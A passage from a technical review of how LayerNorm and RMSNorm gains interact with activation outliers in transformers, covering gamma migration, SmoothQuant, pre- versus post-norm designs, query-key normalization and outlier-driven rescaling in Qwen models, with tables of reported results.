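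1. Divide the LayerNorm's output at each coordinate $j$ by its gain. The new output is $x'_j=z_j+\beta_j/\gamma_j$, and the old output equals $\gamma_j x'_j$.
2. Round $x'$ to low precision instead of the old output.
3. Fold the gain into the next weight matrix $W$ by multiplying column $j$ by $\gamma_j$. Every entry of the product stays the same, because $\sum_j W_{ij}(\gamma_j x'_j)=\sum_j (W_{ij}\gamma_j)x'_j$.
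4. Multiply $x'_j$ by $\gamma_j$ on the residual branch, because under post-norm the next addition needs the old values.

The gains can be moved into the next layer because every token shares them. Without rounding, the network still computes exactly the same function. The move adds no computation when the model runs, because the multiplication on the residual branch replaces the one inside the LayerNorm.

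The table gives the 6-bit cosine similarities, in percent, for the attention LayerNorms of the film-review model and for the weight matrices they feed. Layers are numbered from 1 here, so layer 5 is the one Wei and colleagues call layer 4.

| Layer | Output with gain | Output without gain | Original weights | Weights with gain folded in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.16 | 99.23 | 99.95 | 99.95 |
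| 2 | 97.03 | 99.22 | 99.95 | 99.95 |
| 3 | 97.61 | 99.11 | 99.95 | 99.95 |
| 4 | 94.37 | 99.02 | 99.95 | 99.90 |
| 5 | 93.41 | 98.99 | 99.95 | 99.90 |
| 6 | 93.53 | 99.00 | 99.95 | 99.92 |
| 7 | 93.31 | 98.99 | 99.95 | 99.94 |
| 8 | 93.61 | 98.83 | 99.95 | 99.95 |
| 9 | 94.56 | 98.70 | 99.95 | 99.95 |
| 10 | 95.62 | 99.05 | 99.95 | 99.95 |
| 11 | 96.13 | 99.44 | 99.95 | 99.91 |
| 12 | 98.57 | 99.07 | 99.95 | 99.94 |

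In layer 5, removing the gain reduces the angle between the rounded and exact outputs from about 21 degrees to 8. The corresponding angle for the weights grows only slightly, from 1.8 degrees to 2.6. Wei and colleagues explain that the weight matrix has no outliers at the same dimensions, so folding in a large gain does not stretch its range by the same factor.

The benefit varies between models. In BART, removing the gain raises the similarity by 9 to 15 points in the encoder's attention LayerNorms and by up to 23 points in the decoder. In RoBERTa, the improvement is at most 1.6 points, which fits Kovaleva and colleagues' finding that RoBERTa's outliers appear more in its biases than in its gains. Gamma migration still raised RoBERTa's 6-bit accuracy on MNLI from 34.9% to 53.5% with the simplest way of choosing the rounding range. The unquantized model's accuracy is 87.8%.

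Gamma migration should make an outlier larger where the gain damps it. In layer 11 of BERT-base, the output LayerNorm's gain at dimension 381 is 0.185. Removing that LayerNorm's gains would raise an output of 6 at that coordinate to 32, while a typical value would rise only from about 0.8 to 1. Wei and colleagues report the effect of removing the gain only for the LayerNorms that quantize worst, which in BERT are the ones after attention. Their results are good evidence that those gains amplify outliers, but they don't show that BERT's other gains do.

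### Trading a gain against a weight column

Under pre-norm, step 4 is unnecessary because the normalization layer's output goes only to the next weight matrices. Dividing $\gamma_j$ and any bias $\beta_j$ by a nonzero number $c$ and multiplying column $j$ of those matrices by $c$ therefore leaves the function unchanged.

A two-dimensional example shows how different the same network can look. Take the normalized vector (1.4, 0.2), whose root mean square is 1. The second coordinate has a gain of 1 and feeds the weight column (4, −3). The first coordinate's gain and column vary:

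| First gain | First weight column | Vector after the gain | Product with the matrix | First gain × column norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (30, 40) | (0.14, 0.2) | (5, 5) | 5 |
| 1 | (3, 4) | (1.4, 0.2) | (5, 5) | 5 |
| 10 | (0.3, 0.4) | (14, 0.2) | (5, 5) | 5 |

In the first row, the gain seems to suppress the first coordinate, which becomes smaller than the second. In the last row, the first coordinate is 70 times as large as the second. The next block receives (5, 5) in every row.

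The size of a pre-norm gain therefore means little until it is multiplied by the norm of the weight column it feeds. In an attention block, the query, key and value matrices all read the same normalized vector, so the relevant column is their three columns for that coordinate stacked together. If the gain in the example fell from 1 to 0.1 while the column stayed at (3, 4), the product with the matrix would change to (1.22, −0.04), and the gain would damp the coordinate. The column norms also need checking for the very small gains at the outlier dimensions of some recent decoders (models that generate text one token at a time).

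Where you measure an outlier also matters, because the values after the gain depend on how the network divides a factor between the gain and the next layer's weights. The residual stream and the normalized values before the gain are the same in all three rows.

### Choosing gains that are easier to quantize

Gamma migration always removes the whole gain. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) instead measures how large each coordinate gets and chooses a scale to match. In its experiments on OPT-66B, a language model from Meta, average accuracy on four tests fell from 69.5% to 33.1% when all activations shared one 8-bit scale, but only to 69.4% when each coordinate had its own. Fast matrix-multiplication hardware cannot easily apply a separate scale to each input coordinate, so SmoothQuant builds the scales into the model beforehand.

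It divides activation coordinate $j$ by a factor $s_j$ and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor:

$$s_j=\frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}} .$$

Here $X_j$ contains the coordinate's values over a set of sample texts, $W_j$ contains the weights that read it, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the range moves into the weights. If the activation comes from a LayerNorm, dividing it by $s_j$ only requires replacing $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ with $\gamma_j/s_j$ and $\beta_j/s_j$.

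With $\alpha=0.5$, each coordinate's activation and weights end up with the same maximum. Xiao and colleagues report outliers about 100 times as large as most other activation values. If the original weights are similar across coordinates, the outlier and its weights both end up about 10 times as large as the others. Moving the whole range into the weights made the weights hard to quantize. SmoothQuant therefore gives outlier coordinates smaller gains without any training and without changing the function the model computes, so a small gain alone does not show that a coordinate is unimportant.

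Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier Suppression+*, point out that the LayerNorm gain does not always match the distribution of the outliers, which is a weakness of gamma migration. Their newer method also subtracts a constant $z_j$ from each coordinate before dividing by $s_j$:

$$\gamma_j\leftarrow\frac{\gamma_j}{s_j},\qquad \beta_j\leftarrow\frac{\beta_j-z_j}{s_j}.$$

When coordinate $j$ is shifted by $z_j$ and then divided by $s_j$, the next layer's weights absorb $s_j$ and its bias absorbs the effect of $z_j$. In OPT-66B, one coordinate ranges from −97 to −58 and another from 5.7 to 43, so together they span 140. Centring each coordinate on zero reduces the span to about 40, and dividing the first by 3.9 then brings it within ±5. Most of the first coordinate's magnitude was a constant offset, which the next layer's bias can hold equally well. When only linear layers follow,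 the size of a LayerNorm bias is therefore as ambiguous as the size of a gain.

This freedom is a standard tool in 2026 quantization work, though it is often not enough. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) still applies SmoothQuant with $\alpha=0.5$ before rounding to 4 bits, while *KroQuant* (2026) replaces per-coordinate scaling with a transform that mixes coordinates within blocks. McLean and colleagues fold the gains into the next weight matrix even during training, because their low-precision format makes it awkward to multiply individual coordinates.

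A survey by Jokar (2026), *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, concludes that per-coordinate scaling alone is not enough when both weights and activations are quantized to 4 bits. *Rotated Runtime Smooth* (2024) gives one reason: SmoothQuant moves part of the outlier into the weights instead of eliminating it. Many methods therefore rotate the vectors, which spreads a large coordinate over many others. According to Jokar, the worst-case ratio of the largest value to the typical one is on the order of $\sqrt{d}$, the same limit as for normalized values, and a random rotation reduces it to the order of $\sqrt{\log d}$. Rotating the residual stream of an RMSNorm model generally requires folding the gains first, because a rotation mixes coordinates that have different gains.

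## Why it matters whether normalization comes before or after each block

In a post-norm model such as BERT, a gain scales the residual stream as well as the next block's input. When Wei and colleagues folded BERT's gains into the next weight matrix, they therefore had to keep a multiplication on the residual branch, which a pre-norm model would not need.

### One coordinate through both designs

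Suppose all coordinates of the residual stream start with the same magnitude, and one of them has a gain of 1.5 in every normalization layer while the others have a gain of 1. Assume for now that the blocks add nothing to the stream and that the model uses RMSNorm, so dividing by the RMS preserves the ratios between coordinates. The table shows the size of the chosen coordinate relative to the others.

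| Normalization layers passed | Post-norm stream | Pre-norm stream | Copy read by the next pre-norm block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 25.6 | 1 | 1.5 |

Under post-norm, each normalization layer's output feeds into the next, so the gains multiply. A coordinate with a gain of 1.5 in eight successive normalization layers grows by a factor of $1.5^8\approx 25.6$ relative to coordinates with a gain of 1. At width 768, it ends at about 21.8 while the others shrink to 0.85, because each layer rescales the vector to a fixed overall size before applying its gains. Gains below 1 also compound, so eight gains of 0.5 would leave a coordinate at 1/256 of its original relative size. BERT-base has 24 of these normalization steps in its 12 layers.

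Under pre-norm, each block uses a normalized copy of the stream, which the network then discards. The gain can therefore affect the stream only through what the block adds to it. The gain of the final normalization, just before the prediction, does multiply the stream directly, but no block uses the result.

The figure of 25.6 holds only if the blocks add nothing to the residual stream. If each post-norm block instead adds to every coordinate an amount equal to an ordinary coordinate's current value, each step changes the ratio $r$ to $1.5(r+1)/2$. The ratio is then 2.8 after eight steps and never exceeds 3. If the blocks add only a fifth as much, the ratio reaches 10.9 after eight steps and keeps growing. Gains therefore compound strongly only where the blocks' outputs are small compared with the stream.

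In BERT-base, repeated LayerNorm gains shrink the outlier at coordinate 381 relative to the other coordinates. An output LayerNorm with a gain near 0.4 at this coordinate, against a mean of about 0.83, roughly halves its relative size. The coordinate keeps its relative size only if about 1.1 times its existing value is added in each such layer. The blocks most likely add this amount, which would mean that they keep rewriting the outlier. This is an inference from the weights, since Kovaleva and colleagues report no measurements of what the blocks write at 381.

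### Removing an outlier from GPT-2

The position of the normalization also determines how an experimenter can remove an outlier. The BERT experiments zeroed a coordinate's gain and bias. In a pre-norm model, this would remove the coordinate only from the blocks' inputs, and its value would remain in the residual stream.

In GPT-2 large, a pre-norm model with 770 million parameters, Kovaleva and colleagues therefore zeroed the weights and biases that every layer's feed-forward block uses to write to a coordinate. That is about 185,000 parameters per coordinate, or 0.024% of the model, compared with 24 in a 12-layer BERT.

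Zeroing one dimension raised GPT-2's loss on Wikipedia text from 3.0 to 3.2. Zeroing the gains and biases of two dimensions raised ELECTRA's loss from 4.8 to 8.1 and XLNet's from 5.2 to 8.4. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed six dimensions of GPT-2 together, its perplexity rose more than 300-fold, which corresponds to a loss of at least 8.7.

They suggest that GPT-2 tolerates the loss of one dimension better because it is larger than the other models. But the intervention is also weaker, because the embedding and the attention blocks can still write to the coordinate. The six-dimension result shows that GPT-2 relies heavily on some coordinates, though they report no matching test with six random ones.

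### Output norms put a gain on what each block writes

Some newer models also normalize a block's output before adding it to the stream:

$$x \leftarrow x+\mathrm{Norm}\big(F(\mathrm{Norm}(x))\big).$$

In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) name this design after the Greek prefix for "around", because normalization surrounds the block. They also normalize the embeddings and the final stream. They list Google's Gemma 2 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 among the open models that normalize block outputs, and note that neither team closely examined how this limits large values.

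The gain of an output norm directly scales what the block writes to each coordinate. Like a post-norm gain, it affects the stream. It can't be folded into the block's output matrix, because the norm's division comes between them. But it multiplies only what the block adds, so it does not compound. If the embedding and eight block outputs each contribute equally to every coordinate before the gain, an output gain of 1.5 in every block gives a ratio of $(1+8\times1.5)/9\approx1.44$. A ratio of 25.6 would require a gain of nearly 29.

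An output norm also limits how large a value one block can add to the residual stream. At the width of LLaMA2-7B, normalized values cannot exceed 64, so a block would need an output gain of at least 31 to add a value of 2,000. An ordinary pre-norm block has no such limit.

Kim and colleagues compared the three designs in models of 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. They trained each model on 30 billion tokens with each of five random seeds. To see how the stream grows with depth, they ran 1,000 text samples through the models and measured the magnitude and variance of the stream's values at each layer.

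Before training, the variance in the pre-norm model rose about linearly with depth. After training, it rose exponentially. The output-norm model stayed closer to linear growth, which Kim and colleagues explain by the nearly constant variance $\beta_0$ of a normalized output:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{l+1})\approx \mathrm{Var}(x_l)+\beta_0 .$$

The table gives their results for the 1.5-billion-parameter models. The benchmark score is an average over five tests of reasoning and common sense, excluding runs in which training failed.

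| Design | Variance across depth after training | Evaluation loss | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | Roughly constant | 5.38 | 45.5 |
| Pre-norm | Exponential growth | 3.29 | 53.7 |
| Input and output norms | Roughly linear growth | 3.18 | 56.6 |

The division seems to matter more than the learned gain. When Kim and colleagues fixed all output gains at 1, the models still reached a lower loss than pre-norm models and had fewer sudden jumps in the size of their gradients. Training the gains improved the results only slightly. They found this at both 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

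Their analysis of the gradients gives one reason. In a pre-norm model, the gradient for a feed-forward block's last weight matrix grows in proportion to the block's internal activations, so very large activations can cause very large updates. With an output norm, the bound on this gradient is divided by the size of the block's output, which usually grows with those activations.

Kim and colleagues connect the growth under pre-norm with massive activations, but they measure variance, and the same variance could come from all 2,048 coordinates growing together or from one growing alone. Their results are therefore good evidence that output norms control the size of the stream, but only indirect evidence about outlier dimensions.

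### Outliers form in both positions

Kurtosis measures how concentrated the values are. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) compared kurtosis across several types and positions of normalization. They trained six-layer models, with a width of 768 and about 130 million parameters, to predict the next token of code. Training ran for 80,000 steps with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, at a peak learning rate of 0.001.

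They computed each coordinate's root mean square over many tokens, then the kurtosis of the resulting 768 values without subtracting their mean. This kurtosis is 1 when all the values are equal and 768 when all but one are zero.

Kurtosis became large under both pre-norm and post-norm, with both LayerNorm and RMSNorm, and even in a pre-norm model with no gains. He et al. write that the peak in the pre-norm models was more than four orders of magnitude above the starting value. This is impossible for a measure that runs from 1 to 768, unless they counted only the excess above 1.

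The post-norm model had outliers even though its residual stream stayed small. In every layer but the first, the stream was smaller overall than in a comparison model without normalization layers, but its kurtosis was much higher. Post-norm evidently limits the vector's total size without preventing a few coordinates from accounting for most of it.

We can't tell from this comparison how much the gains contributed under post-norm. He and colleagues measured the stream as it leaves each layer, which in a post-norm model is after the gain and bias have been applied. In a pre-norm model, no gain acts directly on the stream they measured. Isolating the gain's contribution under post-norm would also require measuring the kurtosis just after the division.

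### Normalizing queries and keys

He and colleagues also added and removed normalization layers inside the pre-norm design. The largest differences came from query-key normalization, which is not applied to the residual stream. An attention block multiplies its input by separate matrices to produce a query, a key and a value for each token. The product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the scores determine how much of each token's value the block gathers. Query-key normalization applies a normalization layer to the queries and keys.

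The table shows the highest kurtosis reached during training at the input to the second layer, as a mean and standard deviation over three seeds. In every row except the first, the model scales down each block's output before adding it to the stream. The last column measures how similar the vectors of different tokens are.

| Normalization in each layer | Outputs scaled down | Peak kurtosis | Peak similarity between tokens |
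|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | No | 131.8 ± 21.2 | 0.72 |
| Standard pre-norm | Yes | 46.4 ± 14.0 | 0.47 |
| Standard pre-norm and query-key normalization | Yes | 12.7 ± 10.2 | 0.24 |
| The same, without the norm before the feed-forward block | Yes | 11.8 ± 8.0 | 0.29 |
| Query-key normalization and a norm before the value matrix | Yes | 6.4 ± 1.3 | 0.27 |
| Query-key normalization and a norm before the query and key matrices | Yes | 2.5 ± 0.9 | 0.15 |
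| A norm before the query and key matrices only | Yes | 64.0 ± 49.5 | 0.37 |

All four models with query-key normalization peaked at a kurtosis below 13 on average, while the three without it averaged 46 or more. Scaling down the blocks' outputs also reduced the peak, from 132 to 46. Removing the norm before the feed-forward block made little difference.

He and colleagues draw attention to the norm before the value matrix. When a model has neither this norm nor the one before the feed-forward block, block outputs grow in proportion to stream values, at least at the start of training. They think breaking this proportionality encourages outliers. The last row complicates this explanation, because that model has neither norm and still averaged 64. But its results varied so much between seeds that the average is not very reliable.

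They also argue that outliers are more likely when different tokens have similar vectors. Let $X$ be the matrix of stream vectors for $n$ tokens, scaled so that the average squared value is 1. Then

$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X)+\sum_{i\neq j}(X^{\top}X)_{ij}^2=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^{\top})_{\alpha\beta}^2 .$$

The right-hand side is large when the tokens' vectors point in similar directions, so either the kurtosis or the correlations between different coordinates on the left-hand side must also be large. He and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations could account for the whole increase, so similar tokens do not have to produce outliers.

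Dropping the second term on the left of the equation and dividing by $n^2d^2$ also shows that the mean squared similarity is at least $\mathrm{Kurt}(X)/d$. For the standard pre-norm model this is 131.8/768, or 0.17, so the root mean square similarity is at least 0.41. The outliers could therefore account for a good part of the 0.72 in the table, since sharing one huge coordinate is enough to make vectors similar.

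*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) found a similar effect of query-key normalization in models trained on English web text. Vemula took the average magnitude of each dimension over all tokens and divided the largest of these averages by their median. In a standard pre-norm model with 290 million parameters, this ratio was 28.3. Adding query-key normalization reduced it to 6.8, with nearly the same validation loss.

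Despite the paper's title, the large coordinate in the standard model fits the definition of an outlier dimension better than that of a massive activation. Its magnitude at the first token was 1.01 times its average over all tokens, so it was about equally large everywhere. It was also the most extreme coordinate in 92% of the layers measured. With query-key normalization, a different coordinate was the most prominent, and it was the most extreme in only half of the layers.

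The experiment is small, with one seed per design. The 290-million-parameter models were probably undertrained, since their perplexity was about 56, worse than the roughly 41 of Vemula's 160-million-parameter models. A ratio of 6.8 also means that the outlier shrank but did not disappear.

Vemula's main experiment tested whether outliers arise because a single residual stream has to serve both intermediate work and prediction. It split the stream into one part for each purpose. An outlier still formed in the prediction stream, concentrated at the first token and with a ratio of 7.0. Vemula concludes that the model needs such a feature, although the experiment does not show what the model uses it for.

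Query-key normalization has its own gains in many models, but they scale the coordinates of queries and keys. Each of those coordinates is a weighted sum of all the residual stream's coordinates, so these gains cannot single out one coordinate of the stream. The results of He and colleagues and of Vemula therefore suggest that how attention computes its scores strongly affects the size of outliers, separately from any gain applied to the outlier dimension.

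One possible reason is that query-key normalization limits attention scores. With gains of 1, queries and keys of width 64 have a length of at most 8, so their score cannot exceed 8 after the usual division by 8. Without this limit, a large and stable coordinate in the residual stream could help an attention block produce very high scores for particular tokens, so training might favour such a coordinate. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

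## Very small gains at the outlier dimensions of recent language models

Training can give an outlier dimension an unusual pre-norm gain, even though that gain cannot change the residual stream directly. In a January 2026 paper, Qiu and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, report that this gain is close to zero in language models they trained.

The clearest case is a 24.6-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small feed-forward networks. The model has 24 layers, a width of 2,048 and RMSNorm before each block. Coordinate 304 is persistently large across tokens, and values in the residual stream peak at 1,960. Most gains stay near their starting value of 1, but the gain at coordinate 304 moves away from 1 in every layer and falls as low as 0.004.

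BERT-base's dimension 381 also has small gains, but they shrink the outlier in the stream itself. At coordinate 304, the gains shrink only the copy that each block takes as input, and the outlier keeps its full size in the stream.

### How one large coordinate rescales the others

Qiu and colleagues call their explanation outlier-driven rescaling. The large coordinate raises RMSNorm's shared denominator, which shrinks all the others. The small gain then removes most of the large coordinate. They compare this to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the attention but have small value vectors. Attention weights sum to 1, so a sink reduces the weight left for other tokens while contributing little to the output.

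They also prove a bound on the size of the norm's output. Let $u=x/\lVert x\rVert$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the Euclidean length of the stream vector, so that the squares of $u$'s entries sum to 1. Let $k$ be the outlier coordinate and $r=|u_k|$ its size as a fraction of that length. Since $\mathrm{RMS}(x)=\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt d$, the norm's output is $y_i=\sqrt d\,\gamma_i u_i$. If $g$ is the largest magnitude among the other gains, then

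$$\frac1d\sum_i y_i^2=\gamma_k^2r^2+\sum_{i\neq k}\gamma_i^2u_i^2\;\le\;\gamma_k^2r^2+g^2(1-r^2),$$

and therefore

$$\mathrm{RMS}(y)\le g\sqrt{(1-r^2)+(\gamma_k/g)^2r^2}.$$

The published proof defines $u$ by dividing by the root mean square, which would make the squared entries of $u$ sum to $d$ instead of 1. Dividing by the Euclidean length fixes this and gives the same bound.

With $\gamma_k=0.004$ and $g=1$, the second term under the root is negligible. If the outlier has $r=0.9$, the output's root mean square is at most $\sqrt{0.19}\approx0.44$. If the outlier's gain were 1, the bound would be 1 for every $r$. The other coordinates would shrink just as much, but the outlier's output would offset the shrinkage.

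The table shows how large an outlier this takes at width 2,048, when all other coordinates are 1 and have a gain of 1.

| Outlier in the stream | Fraction of length, $r$ | Other coordinates after division | Outlier after division | Outlier after a gain of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.004 |
| 26 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 22.5 | 0.09 |
| 93 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 40.7 | 0.16 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 44.7 | 0.18 |
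| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.045 | 45.2 | 0.18 |

An outlier of 93 reduces the other dimensions to 0.44 of their original scale. The gain makes the outlier 250 times smaller relative to the others, but in the last row it is still four times as large as they are.

Reducing every gain could not replace the outlier, because a gain is the same for every token, while the outlier's relative size can vary between tokens. Even an outlier of constant size preserves most of the difference in size between tokens, which RMSNorm would otherwise remove. Suppose one token's ordinary coordinates are all 1 and another's are all 2. Without an outlier, RMSNorm outputs 1 for both. With an outlier fixed at 300, the outputs are 0.15 and 0.29, so the second token's are still nearly twice the first's.

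Sun and colleagues provide independent evidence for the first step. They followed token vectors through the attention norm of LLaMA2-7B and of Phi-2, a Microsoft model that uses LayerNorm. At tokens with massive activations, those few values almost completely determined the denominator and pushed the normal values towards zero. In LLaMA2-7B, a value of 2,000 makes the root mean square at least 31, and dividing by it shrinks the median value of 0.2 to about 0.006.

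The second step may not apply to massive activations. Sun and colleagues emphasize that these values remain extreme after the division, which makes the normalized vectors of the affected tokens almost identical. Qiu and colleagues think attention sinks depend on such vectors, with a few large entries and the rest near zero. If so, a gain of 0.004 at those coordinates would interfere with the sinks by shrinking the large entries. Sun and colleagues give no gain values, so their measurements support the account of the denominator but not that of the small gain.

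### Retraining with other ways to rescale

If outliers exist to rescale the other coordinates, a network that can rescale them another way should develop smaller outliers. Qiu and colleagues tested this in dense models with 2 billion parameters and a width of 2,048, trained on 120 billion tokens. All the models in the table use gated attention, which scales attention outputs by learned factors that depend on the token. Gating reduces attention sinks and massive activations but leaves the outlier dimensions.

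| Change to the model | Peak stream value | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Cap stream values at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Cap stream values at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Add a learned vector before each norm | 640 | 1.954 |
| Add a gate after each norm | 430 | 1.951 |

Capping the values at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Qiu and colleagues see this as evidence that outlier dimensions contribute to performance. But the cap is a weak test, because RMSNorm's output doesn't depend on a vector's overall size. The network could keep the outlier about 93 times as large as the other values by holding it at 10 and shrinking them to about 0.11. Without gated attention, training diverged at caps of 100 or lower. Qiu and colleagues conclude that disrupting the rescaling inside attention is the main cause of instability.

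The learned vector, which they call PreAffine, multiplies each stream coordinate before the division:

$$y=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(a\odot x).$$

Here $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Unlike an ordinary gain, $a$ affects the denominator. In a model trained this way, the entry of $a$ at coordinate 1326 reached 7.19, so a stream value of 13 there affects the denominator as much as a value of 93 would without $a$. Much of the outlier's size therefore came from a learned parameter rather than the stream. The gain after the division was only 0.06 at this coordinate, so the coordinate that dominates the denominator again had a small gain.

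In the larger mixture-of-experts model trained with PreAffine, outliers surged during the first tenth of the run, then quickly declined. Qiu and colleagues suggest that $a$ was at first too small to do the rescaling, so the network temporarily relied on large values in the residual stream. The final peak was 988, about half the baseline's 1,960.

PreAffine still creates large values inside the normalization layer. Before rounding, the PreAffine model and the baseline averaged 53.0 and 52.7 on 11 benchmarks. When Qiu and colleagues applied SmoothQuant and then rounded weights and activations to 4 bits, the PreAffine model's average fell by 2.8 points and the baseline's by 1.5.

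The gate acts after the norm. It computes a factor between 0 and 1 for each coordinate from the normalized vector itself:

$$y'=\sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{swish}(W_1y)\big)\odot y .$$

The matrix $W_1$ compresses the vector to 16 numbers, and $W_2$ expands it again. Swish is a smooth nonlinear function, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps each factor between 0 and 1. The gates add 3.7 million parameters in total to the 2-billion-parameter model. With these gates, the gain farthest from 1 was 0.73. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a network that can rescale explicitly no longer needs to suppress particular dimensions.

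However, the gate, rather than the gain, could be suppressing the outlier coordinates. It has a separate factor for each coordinate, and Qiu and colleagues report that coordinates with large normalized values tend to get smaller factors. A gain near 1 therefore does not by itself show that the following block receives the coordinate at full strength.

The variant with a single factor for the whole vector is better evidence for the rescaling account. It can only shrink a token's whole vector, not a single coordinate, and the outlier is supposed to shrink the other coordinates in the same way. This variant reduced the outliers about as much as the full gate did, but its loss stayed close to the baseline's. Letting a network rescale explicitly therefore seems to reduce outliers, while the improvement in loss depends on a separate factor for each coordinate.

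The result also holds for other kinds of attention. Linear attention, which lacks the softmax that makes attention weights sum to 1, eliminated massive activations but not outlier dimensions. Adding the gate to a linear-attention model reduced its peak from 510 to 110 and its loss from 1.933 to 1.929. In a model that mixes linear and softmax attention, the peak fell from 1,100 to 780 and the loss from 1.921 to 1.918. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, the gate raised the benchmark average from 52.7 to 54.8, and 4-bit rounding then lowered it by 1.2 points.

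Changing the feed-forward block gave less direct evidence. The usual block, SwiGLU, uses a swish function, which can produce very large values. Replacing swish with a sigmoid, which cannot exceed 1, reduced the peak from 6,000 to 1,300 in a model without gated attention and raised the loss by 0.011. With both gated attention and gates after the norms, the sigmoid version had a slightly lower loss than SwiGLU (1.948 against 1.951). Qiu and colleagues take this result as further support for the rescaling account. But the sigmoid version's loss was already 0.002 lower with gated attention alone, so the comparison is more informative about attention than about normalization.

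The loss differences for PreAffine and the gate are small (0.003 and 0.006), and the results table has only one run per design, so it doesn't show how much the loss varies across random seeds. The benchmark results point in a similar direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, at least for the gate. Qiu and colleagues say they did not investigate why training needs this kind of rescaling, and they leave the theory open.

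Large weights on coordinate 304 could cancel the small gain, so their size needs checking, but Qiu and colleagues do not report it. It also needs checking whether the small gain or the large coordinate comes first. Training might shrink the gain because the coordinate is already large, or a small gain might let the coordinate grow without disturbing the blocks. Outliers do not require a small gain, since He and colleagues found them in a pre-norm model with no gains.

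### Gains near 100 in other Qwen models

Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, describe the gains of Qwen models very differently, reporting values above 1. They studied outliers during training in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format, and compared models with softmax attention to models with linear attention. They report that gains in the softmax-attention models generally increase with depth and often reach about 100. For the linear-attention models, they give a typical gain of about 2 in one passage but gains below 1 in other passages. They conclude that RMSNorm amplifies Qwen's activations and so produces systematic outliers.

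Large gains alone do not show that normalization enlarges outliers, because a gain does this only if it is large compared with the others in its layer and acts on a coordinate that is already large. The text by Dong and colleagues does not give the gain at any named outlier dimension or identify the normalization layers with gains near 100. Those gains could belong to the layers that normalize queries and keys in Qwen3, which do not act on stream coordinates. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions rest largely on correlations observed during training.

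The two papers' results are compatible where their models are similar. The mixture-of-experts models of Qiu and colleagues follow the design of Qwen3-Next, and Dong and colleagues find that Qwen3-Next's gains are generally below 1. They attribute this to weight decay, which pulls the gains towards zero during training.

Both patterns could occur in the same layer. An outlier of 1,000 shrinks ordinary values of 1 to 0.045. Large gains of about 22 at the ordinary coordinates would restore those values, while a tiny gain at the outlier dimension would keep the outlier out of the block's input. This is a conjecture, but anyone can check it in a public Qwen3 model by comparing each dimension's gain with its typical magnitude in the residual stream.

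Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found a case in which gains do amplify. They traced the massive activation at the first token in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. They compared the lengths of token vectors after the norm. RMSNorm's division gives every vector the same length, so any difference in length afterwards must come from the gains.

Before layer 7, the first token's vector was about as long after the norm as other tokens' vectors. In layer 7, the norm before the feed-forward block made it much longer. An unusually large share of its squared length was in the coordinates with the largest gains. The feed-forward block then amplified the vector into the massive activation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward block is the main source of the massive activation, while the norm before it regulates its size.

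These gains act just before the massive activation appears. The feed-forward block can read from one set of coordinates and write to another, so the massive activation need not appear at the high-gain coordinates. One model could therefore have large gains that help trigger a massive activation at the first token and very small gains at a persistent outlier dimension. Shi and colleagues argue that later attention norms mainly amplify coordinates that are already dominant, which would be the opposite of what Qiu and colleagues found at coordinate 304. But Shi and colleagues' claim concerns the massive activation of one token, not a dimension that is large at most tokens.

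A fine-tuned Qwen3-4B does not seem to need all of its large gains. When Shi and colleagues masked some of the high-gain coordinates in its attention input, its average score on five tests rose slightly, from 64.4 to 64.9, without further training.

### Nearly uniform gains in GPT-Neo

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) found neither very large nor very small gains in GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open pre-norm model that uses LayerNorm, but they looked only at overall statistics. The variance of the gains, averaged over all the model's LayerNorms, was 0.0078 (a standard deviation of about 0.09). They wanted to know whether LayerNorm changes the directions in the stream that affect a prediction. In the three cases they tabulate, taking LayerNorm into account turned these directions by less than 4 degrees.

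Much of the network's computation may not follow individual coordinates. Each gain scales only one coordinate, so training may gain little benefit from making the gains differ, and they settle at nearly the same value. This is consistent with the models of Qiu and colleagues, where the gains of most dimensions also stayed close to 1.

However, the variance of a layer's gains can be low even when a few of them are extreme. At GPT-Neo-1.3B's width of 2,048, a layer with one gain of 0.004 and all others at 1 would have a variance of only 0.0005. With 16 gains of zero and the rest at 1, the variance would be 0.0078, the value Dunefsky and Cohan report. Their figure is therefore compatible with a near-zero gain at an outlier dimension, but checking whether GPT-Neo has one would require looking at the individual gains.

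## Training transformers without per-dimension gains

Researchers cannot tell from a trained model's gains whether its outliers would have formed without them, so they have to remove the gains before training begins. Pre-norm models allow a clean test because their gains can be folded into the weights that follow, so a network without gains can still compute the same functions. Any change in its outliers must therefore come from how training proceeded.

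### Outliers form under Adam without gains

Elhage and colleagues ran this test on their 200-million-parameter model, which has a width of 1,280. They replaced LayerNorm with a single-scale norm,

$$y_i=\alpha\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)},$$

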